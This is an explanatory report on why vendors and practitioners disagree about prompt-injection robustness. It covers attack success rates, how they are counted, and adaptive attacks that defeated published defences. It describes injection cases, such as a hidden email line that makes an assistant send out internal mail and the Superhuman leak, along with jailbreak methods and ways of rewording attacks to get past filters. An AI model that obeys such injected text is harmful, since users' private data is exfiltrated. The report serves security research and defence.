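# Why practitioners and vendors disagree about trends in prompt injection robustness

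## Prompt injection and the two claims about its trend

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were a legitimate instruction. The attack matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by browsing, sending email or running code. Model developers publish success rates for these attacks, and the rates have been falling from one model generation to the next. Many of the people who build agents, or who regularly try to break them, say the problem is as far from solved as it was when the attack was named in 2022.

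### A hostile email in the inbox

A user might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which is from a stranger. In that message, perhaps in white type on a white background, the stranger has written a line telling the assistant to gather the company's recent internal correspondence and send it to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant sends the correspondence, and the user may see only a summary. Anthropic gives almost this example in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model). Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", keeps a public log of real cases. In January 2026 he recorded one involving the email company Superhuman, which has since issued a fix. When asked to summarise recent mail, Superhuman's assistant passed the content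 of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker (Willison, 2026).

Both cases are indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes something that the assistant later reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application itself. The standard example, from *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), is a translation app whose developer has told the model to translate whatever the user enters. A user enters a new instruction instead, and the app replies in pirate-style English. This does little harm because the app holds no secrets and can only return text. An assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send email could do much more harm.

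The disagreement about trends is almost entirely about indirect prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind technical report, defines injection as an attack by a third party whose interests conflict with the user's, which excludes direct injection. Anthropic similarly defines it as a malicious instruction hidden in the results an agent's tools return. Anthropic adds that one hostile web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a specific victim.

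### Why models follow the wrong text

Older software has a similar weakness with a known fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's entry separate from the command so that the database never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. The email assistant joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The model then predicts the next token from everything before it, and nothing in that process separates commands from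 data. A developer can put markers around the untrusted text, but the markers are tokens too, and so is whatever the attacker writes. As Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan put it in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges."

Developers train models to give the user's words priority over anything that turns up in an email. A trained model usually does so, but nothing forces it to. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how models tell the parts of a prompt apart, and Willison summarised their work in June 2026. They found that models can rely more on a passage's style than on its label. Rewriting attack text to look less like the format the model expected cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would barely notice the difference. For reasons like these, David C doubts that anyone will ever mitigate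 prompt injection as completely as programmers have mitigated SQL injection.

Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some products also offer an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. David C prefers fixed rules that limit what the agent can reach or do, since these hold even when the model has followed an injected instruction. How well these safeguards work depends on the surface, the setting in which an agent encounters untrusted content. Anthropic tests coding, browsing and graphical interface use separately, and a model that does well on one can do worse on another.

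### Jailbreaks are a different problem

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, trying to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, whereas in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Kurakin and colleagues call the two "fundamentally different problems with different threat models", yet people constantly confuse them. Willison complained of this in 2024, and Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, a post for the security firm Pillar Security, reports that security teams still hear the terms used interchangeably. The confusion matters in practice because a filter trained on jailbreaks will look for forbidden subjects, and a request to forward last month's sales figures contains none, even when it comes from someone with no right to make it.

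News about jailbreaks is easy to misread for the same reason. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for all its customers. The government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) collected accounts of the episode, including one by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the White House's report. According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused when researchers asked it to review insecure code for security issues, but helped when they then asked it to fix the code. The researchers made these requests themselves, and no third party had inserted any text, so the episode is not evidence about whether a stranger's email can make an assistant act against its user.

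Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since jailbreaking techniques can carry an injection past a filter, as Willison granted in the same 2024 post. The definition of prompt injection is also unclear in another way. In August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that worked in 80% of runs by Rehberger's count. A reader then pointed out that the model had never followed a hostile instruction; the attack exploited the environment in which the agent was working. Willison agreed that this was not classic prompt injection. Anyone counting injection failures has to decide whether to include it.

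### What the claims are

When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said its resistance to prompt injection was more exciting than any of its other scores. He called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted on 25 July. Cat Wu, also of Anthropic, had gone further in a conference interview with Willison about Claude Code's auto mode, saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack."

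The system card supports Cherny on its headline test, a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan, several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. On that benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeds within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, to 2.0% for Opus 5, the lowest of any model in the comparison. But the card's summary is narrower than Cherny's, describing Opus 5 as "our most robust Opus-class model to date". Without safeguards, the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 did better on two surfaces. In coding, 0.31% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 0.56% against Opus 5; in browsing, 0.93% and 3.70% did. These figures are for extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. "Least injectable yet" is therefore true of the Gray Swan benchmark and of graphical interfaces, but not of coding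 or browsing without safeguards.

Some press coverage made stronger claims than Cherny did. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on an attack success rate of zero across 129 browsing scenarios, but the article explains that this result holds only with auto mode switched on.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave a more guarded reading on 31 July. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) reprinted the Gray Swan figures and wrote that nobody can rule out injection altogether, but defenders are "getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." The first commenter objected that the paper Schneier had linked to support the claim of impossibility was about jailbreaks.

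In November 2026 Kurakin and colleagues took the most sceptical position of the three. They concede that older tests are nearly saturated, meaning that the best models now score too well for the tests to separate them, and that human red-teamers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, are succeeding less and less often against the newest models. But they conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved", because a stronger automated attacker still succeeded against models that had scored as robust on earlier tests.

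These claims are largely compatible. Cherny compares a model with its predecessors, while "far from solved" describes how much of the problem is left. An attack success rate can fall by more than half and still leave many attacks succeeding. Schneier holds both views. The conflict is over what the falling rates measure. Kurakin and colleagues argue that the capabilities that make a model more useful also make it a better attacker. If that is right, the success rate of last year's attacks could fall while the risk does not.

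### Who is arguing

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other model developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else. They also sell these models, and a chart showing that prompt injection attacks succeed less often helps sales.

People who build or attack deployed agents instead see finished products with real permissions, in configurations that no benchmark includes. They treat a single successful attack as a finding. In July 2026, the month of Cherny's remark, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

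Firms that sell protection or testing seem to have an interest in raising alarm, but only some of their output does so. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security firm PromptArmor, opens by claiming that existing benchmarks "systematically underrepresent the security risks" of modern agents, and reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 10.0% of its test cases within five attempts. But Gray Swan is also a security firm, and Anthropic's best numbers come from its benchmark. Sellers of protection can also be too reassuring, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

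People's conclusions also don't follow neatly from who employs them. Willison has argued since 2023 that the proposed defences would not hold, and often says that in application security "99% is a failing grade". But after thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant in a public challenge, Willison wrote in June 2026 that the labs' training did appear to be making these attacks "much harder to pull off" (*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison, 2026). In the same post, Willison advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage. By August, in response to Anthropic's claims for auto mode, Willison hoped to be proved wrong about the danger to coding agents but wanted more independent confirmation first.

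Some of the bleakest assessments have come from the developers themselves. The team that wrote "quite far from solved" works at Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), whose fourteen authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaks. That same month OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement that Willison quoted at length. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI likens injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to abolish. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which announced the gains of an earlier model, Opus 4.5, conceded that injection was "far from a solved problem".

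### What the disagreement is about

The same people say that the attacks are getting harder and that the problem remains unsolved, so it is more useful to ask what a given figure or exploit is evidence of than to ask which camp is right.

That depends first on what counts as success. A tester may measure success per attempt, or per task, counting a task if at least one of many attempts gets through. The second rate is usually much higher. The attacker's goal matters as well. Gray Swan's scenarios call for irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unintended payment, whereas Kurakin and colleagues count any action unrelated to the user's request as a success, even a harmless one. A model might refuse an injected request to send money because it looks like fraud, yet still follow harmless injected instructions.

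The attacker's strength matters at least as much. Replaying a fixed list of old attacks tests whether a model has learned to resist those attacks. An adversary who revises attacks based on the model's responses, hundreds of times if necessary, comes closer to testing the underlying weakness. Few real attackers have that much access, though, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

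It also matters who ran the test and who chose the attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate was 2.0% within fifteen attempts on one benchmark and 10.0% within five on another. The two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, and the parties that published the results have different commercial interests.

Even if people agreed completely on the numbers, they could still disagree about how low the risk needs to be. A 2% chance of a bad translation is a nuisance, but the same chance of failure is more serious for an agent that can empty a mailbox, particularly when one web page can reach thousands of such agents. David C leaves that decision to whoever builds the system, and says that if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

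## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate depends heavily on what the tester uses as the denominator. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a graphical-interface test with 14 scenarios. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 in all. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. That is about 15 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

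### Three ways to count

Anthropic reports this result in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded, here 0.54%. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, here 1 in 14, or about 7%. Readers can also calculate the rate per attempt within that one scenario, which is 15 in 200, or 7.5%.

These figures are all correct, but they describe different situations. The 0.54% is the chance that an attempt picked at random from the whole test succeeded. Real attackers don't pick at random, so one who had found the weak scenario would keep attacking it and succeed 7.5% of the time. An attacker facing any of the other 13 scenarios would have failed in all 200 attempts.

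The other common measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a scenario succeeds. A rate per scenario is this same measure, with k set to the number of attempts the tester allowed, so readers need that number to interpret the rate. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario in its coding and interface tests but 10 in its browser test. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios, and they might have succeeded in more if the attacker had been allowed 200 attempts at each, as Shade was.

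### The formula for repeated attempts

There is a simple formula for getting from one attempt to many. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Under this formula, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of tries, even when p is small. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, used it to criticize a published comparison between two jailbreaking methods, one with a success rate of 89% and the other with 31%. The higher-scoring method got 392 responses per harmful request, while the other got only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once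 in 392 tries, so the comparison was little evidence of which method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

Those were jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for prompt injection. The Gray Swan benchmark is a good test of the formula because Anthropic gives results for one attempt and for fifteen. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts about 38% within fifteen attempts, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The table adds two results for Claude models on the same benchmark and two from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Claude models with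 extended thinking and without safeguards against injection.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

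Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, since a rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and would give 2.2% within fifteen attempts. It can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol or for the two tests with 200 attempts. The formula also errs in the same direction every time.

### Why the formula overshoots

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally weak, but in practice a few scenarios account for most of the successes. The July version of the Gray Swan benchmark has 28 scenarios. If one attempt in seven succeeded in six of them and none succeeded in the other 22, a single attempt would succeed 3.1% of the time on average. Fifteen attempts at any one of the six weak scenarios would almost always include a success, so the success rate within fifteen attempts, averaged over all 28 scenarios, would be about 19%. These are almost exactly the numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol. The split is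 invented, and others would fit too, but it shows how uneven the scenarios could be.

The same thing happens whenever scenarios have different success rates. Extra attempts add nothing to the count if a scenario has already broken or cannot break. So if attempts are independent, putting an average rate into the formula always gives an answer that is too high.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the pattern in two other settings, mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. But the average success rate over many problems improves much more slowly, because the hardest problems make up a growing share of those still unsolved.

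In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a replacement for the formula on this idea. They let the success probability vary between harmful requests and used 100 attempts per request to estimate how widely it varies. Their best method predicted jailbreak success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. They also found that a ranking based on one attempt may change with more attempts. Of two jailbreaking methods they tried on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

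The formula's other assumption is that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure makes a better attempt next time, so repeated attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In all five rows of the table, the unevenness of the scenarios outweighs any such effect.

### The same model, twelve times better or less than twice

The coding test for Opus 5 had 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking and no safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. These successes came from 13 scenarios, an average of three or four each. If they had been spread evenly, about 27 scenarios would have broken, according to the formula.

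Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) as on graphical interfaces (0.54%), but the model failed at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 interface scenarios. A company that cares about how many different tasks an attacker could subvert would see a much larger problem in coding.

The choice of count also changes the size of a trend. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate per attempt in coding fell more than twelvefold, from 7.03% to 0.56%, but the number of scenarios that broke fell from 23 to 13, a drop of less than half. Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 in browsing without safeguards also depends on the count. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded about a quarter as often per attempt, but they broke nine scenarios, compared with eleven for Opus 5. People could cite the same row of the table to argue that a model is far more robust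 or that most of the vulnerabilities are still there.

### Opus 4.6 and the 200th attempt

The best-known example of repeated attempts raising the success rate comes from the February card. On graphical interfaces, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In the same card, Anthropic reported no successes in coding, even within 200 attempts.

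The trade publication VentureBeat brought these numbers to a wide audience, telling security teams that "persistent adversaries breach defenses more than half the time," which is easy to misread. Every 200-attempt figure in the interface table is a multiple of one fourteenth, and the July version of the test has 14 scenarios. So 78.6% almost certainly means that attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 14 scenarios, and 57.1% that they did in 8. Neither figure shows that most attacks succeed, or that a persistent attacker has a better than even chance against any particular target.

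Most of the rise in the success rate probably came in the early attempts, against the weakest scenarios, rather than steadily up to the 200th attempt. Three scenarios resisted every attempt. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

Anthropic cautions that the attacker was optimised against Claude, that the scenarios were simplified and that the model could always find the injection, so success rates in real use would probably be lower. These caveats are a reason not to treat 78.6% as a forecast, but it is still a bad result for any deployment where the attacker can retry without penalty.

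### What safeguards and extended thinking change

The probes that screen tool results reduced the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5 in both the coding and the interface test. How much that reduction matters depends on how the remaining successful attacks are distributed.

On graphical interfaces with extended thinking, probes cut the number of successful attacks from about 15 to 7 in 2,800 attempts, but attacks still succeeded in one scenario. If 7.5% of attempts on a scenario succeed, an attacker who repeats independent attempts has an even chance of success after nine. If the 7 successes with probes again came from a single scenario's 200 attempts, the rate there is 3.5%, and an even chance takes twenty attempts. The probes slow the attack, which helps if someone is watching for repeated attempts but may not help much otherwise.

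In coding, probes cut the attack success rate per attempt from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. Within the scenarios that still broke, attacks succeeded about as often as before, a little under 2% of the time. The probes seem to have protected most of the weak scenarios almost completely and done little for the rest.

When successes are this rare, small differences between counts may be due to chance. With probes on, Mythos 5's attack success rate per attempt in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise is poor evidence that probes made the model more vulnerable. Anthropic dismisses a similar rise in one Opus 5 interface result, from 0.39% to 0.43%, as a single extra success in 2,800 attempts.

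Extended thinking has no consistent effect on attack success rates. In coding, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. In browsing, the model's attack success rate was higher with extended thinking, at 31.5% compared with 17.8% without it.

In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in its earlier evaluations. Because the default setting had changed, runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had let the model think. The July coding figures for Opus 5 therefore compared two kinds of thinking. They had seemed to show that thinking made little difference or did slight harm, since 0.56% of attempts succeeded in the runs labelled as with thinking and 0.41% in those labelled as without. When the test was run again with the error fixed, 2.68% of coding attempts against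 Opus 5 succeeded with thinking and 3.61% without.

### What zero successes can rule out

The Decoder based its headline about Opus 5 on zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. A tester who sees no successful attacks can estimate an upper limit on the true success rate, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

If a share r of all such scenarios would break, the chance of seeing none break in n scenarios is (1 − r)^n. Statisticians usually solve for the r that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n (the "rule of three"). For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one successful attack more than 95% of the time. Rates of 1% or 2% remain quite possible.

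The ceiling for scenarios stays at 2.3% even with ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would give only 0.23%, but that treats attempts at the same scenario as independent, which they are not, for the reasons that make the k-attempt formula fail. The zero that Opus 4.6 scored in coding is therefore also weaker evidence than a reader might infer from "200 attempts". If that test had 40 scenarios, as the July version does, it could rule out only a rate above about 7%.

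The ceiling also holds only for scenarios like the ones in the test. The rule requires a random sample of what an agent will meet, whereas Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios, partly to make sure that the model always saw the attack. That choice makes the test harder in one respect, but the test doesn't measure how the model would handle kinds of attack that Anthropic left out.

Opus 5's score of zero with auto mode on is stronger evidence about auto mode than about the model. With auto mode on, Mythos 5 also scored zero, although 71 of the 129 scenarios broke without it, and Opus 4.8 had only one broken scenario.

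### Who decides that an attack succeeded

An attack success rate also depends on which runs are counted as successes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applies two different judges to the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. Their rates of complete success are close, at 5.6% and 5.3%. Their rates differ more for partial compliance, in which the agent goes some of the way towards the attacker's goal: one judge finds it in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. The success rate for the same runs therefore ranges from 5.3% to 12.6%, depending on the judge and on whether partial compliance counts.

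Strict definitions of success lower the rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in the public competition that led to Gray Swan's benchmark, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and pass a test of concealment. An attack that sent off the user's files but failed to conceal this would not have counted.

Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these affect the measured attack success rate. The measured rate is the true success rate times the share of successes the judge catches, plus the failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. The measured rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other.

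At the low rates that developers now report, the judge's most important errors are failed attacks counted as successes. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge counts one in every 200 failed attacks as a success, the measured rate is about 1%, twice the true rate.

Gray Swan's older benchmark has already had a correction of this kind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 63% of the time within 100 attempts. In February, Anthropic reported 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts, after working with Gray Swan to correct grading errors and dropping the direct injections it had previously included. The two figures may also come from different thinking settings, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to the grading corrections alone.

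The tester must also decide whether to count runs in which the agent never reads the attack. If those runs count, an agent that fails to reach the hostile page looks robust. In its February browser test, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model had viewed.

### Before comparing two rates

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both count attempts or both count scenarios, and both allow the same number of attempts per scenario. Even then, the size of the gap depends on how many attempts are allowed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 with one attempt, and 10 times as likely with up to 15 attempts.

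An attack success rate also depends on which safeguards were on, whether thinking was enabled, and what the judge counted as a success. These settings often differ between developers. On the July benchmark, Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while competitors' models ran with whatever protections their developers had added to the public versions. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because people in the red-teaming competition had written attacks against that model.

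The attacker can also bias a comparison between models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for another model under Gray Swan's Shade, but it notes that Shade was trained against Claude models and advises caution in comparing across models.

Finally, two rates are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic was running its models with classifiers that hand some requests to Opus 4.8. On this version, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts 4.8% of the time, up from 2.0% in July. Anthropic reported 1.0% for the newer Fable 5.1. That is a nearly fivefold improvement over Opus 5 on the September test, but it would look like a twofold improvement if compared with Opus 5's July rate.

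## Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Two tests that use the same scenarios and count successes in the same way can still produce very different success rates if only one lets the attacker revise failed attacks. In a static test, the tester prepares the attacks beforehand and doesn't change them in response to the model. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the model's response to each attack to write the next one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a static attacker as one that never queries the target.

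### Between a fixed list and a live attacker

Many published tests fall between the two. The table orders them roughly by how much the attacker can learn about the model under test.

| Kind of test | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Nothing | The attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, chat and banking tasks |
| Attacks transferred from other models | What worked on those models | Gray Swan's benchmark, built from attacks people wrote in a competition |
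| Attacks tuned on the test scenarios | The tasks in detail, but not this model | Anthropic's coding test |
| Automated search against the target | The result of each attempt on this model | Anthropic's graphical-interface test |
| People with feedback | The result of each attempt, and often the agent's actions as well | Bug bounties and live contests |

Anthropic describes both of its Shade tests as adaptive, but it optimised Shade differently for each. For coding, it used a version optimised against an earlier set of models on the same 40 scenarios, then ran it against the new models. For graphical interfaces, it optimised the attacker "directly against the test cases", which seems to mean against the model under test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in both tests, but the coding attacker had not been optimised against Opus 5 and would probably have done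 better if it had been.

This also affects the trend. Anthropic does not name the earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was among them, Shade had been tuned against Opus 4.8 but not against its successor, which would account for part of the twelvefold fall in the coding rate. It is unlikely to account for most of the fall, because the rate fell just as steeply on graphical interfaces, from 7.14% to 0.54%.

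Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks for the browser test, but Anthropic doesn't make clear which model they were attacking. In earlier system cards, Anthropic also reported results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when the July card came out, so no result in that card clearly came from people attacking Opus 5.

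Attacks developed on one model can succeed far less often on another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, took 62 successful attacks on three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and replayed each attack three times against all three. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% of the time against the other two models. Success also depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A low success rate for transferred attacks may mean that a model is robust, or only that it differs from the model the attacks were developed on.

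### Twelve defences

The best-known evidence against static testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero.

Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks. They work in four ways:

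- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that try to recognise an attack.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

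Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to decide which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In search, a language model proposes variations on earlier attempts and a program keeps the best. In the fourth family, people devise the attacks. All four repeatedly propose attacks, score them and improve on the most promising ones.

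The team tested eight of the injection defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, allowing the search up to 800 queries on each. The table shows the results for seven of these defences on two models, and for the same models with no defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
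| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a trained model rather than an addition to one. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tried and RPO in 98%. It also got past Data Sentinel and made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with more than 80% accuracy.

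In the table, the fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, but search broke three quarters of the scenarios. A developer who ran only the fixed attack might have decided that the model needed no protection. Still, GPT-5 Mini was more robust than the headline of "above 90%" suggests, since search succeeded less often than that with every defence. Nasr and colleagues believed that a larger budget would have raised the success rate above 90%, but they did not show it.

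The contest with human attackers had more than 500 entrants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled each submission, and together they beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search broke 69% and people collectively broke all 29. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Most submissions failed; in the Prompt Sandwiching challenge, only 0.2% to 0.3% of those against GPT-5 Mini worked.

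Two choices narrow what the study can show. Nasr and colleagues put no serious limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which set what the agent will do before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on these would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, though such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that depend on a model or filter recognising an attack, but it provides little evidence about designs that restrict the agent's actions.

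The models in the study are now more than a year old. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks have barely worked on frontier models since the autumn of 2025, and simpler kinds of automated search mostly no longer work either. Developers have started to train against adaptive attackers, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker GPT-Red. Attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The study's success rates above 90% are therefore not reliable estimates for today's models. Its lasting result is the gap it found between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks on the same system.

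### How large the gap was in 2026

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with seven of the same defences. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

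These gaps may be somewhat overstated. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they call a "vulnerable subset", and the fixed attacks on 420. If those 40 were easier to break than the rest, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. The team was also introducing its own defence, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%.

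Their explanation for the gap is persuasive, though. Most of these defences judge whether text looks like an attack, so an attacker can keep the goal and change the wording. Training on more attacks does not necessarily help. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attacks that an automated attacker discovered, and the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had found two formulas that worked and kept repeating them, so the model learned to resist those two.

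Some of the gap may come from the extra attempts that an adaptive attacker usually gets, and not from what it learns. Jain and colleagues separated the two effects. In their benchmark of 21 scenarios, about half of them indirect injection, one model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. In the first round, attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

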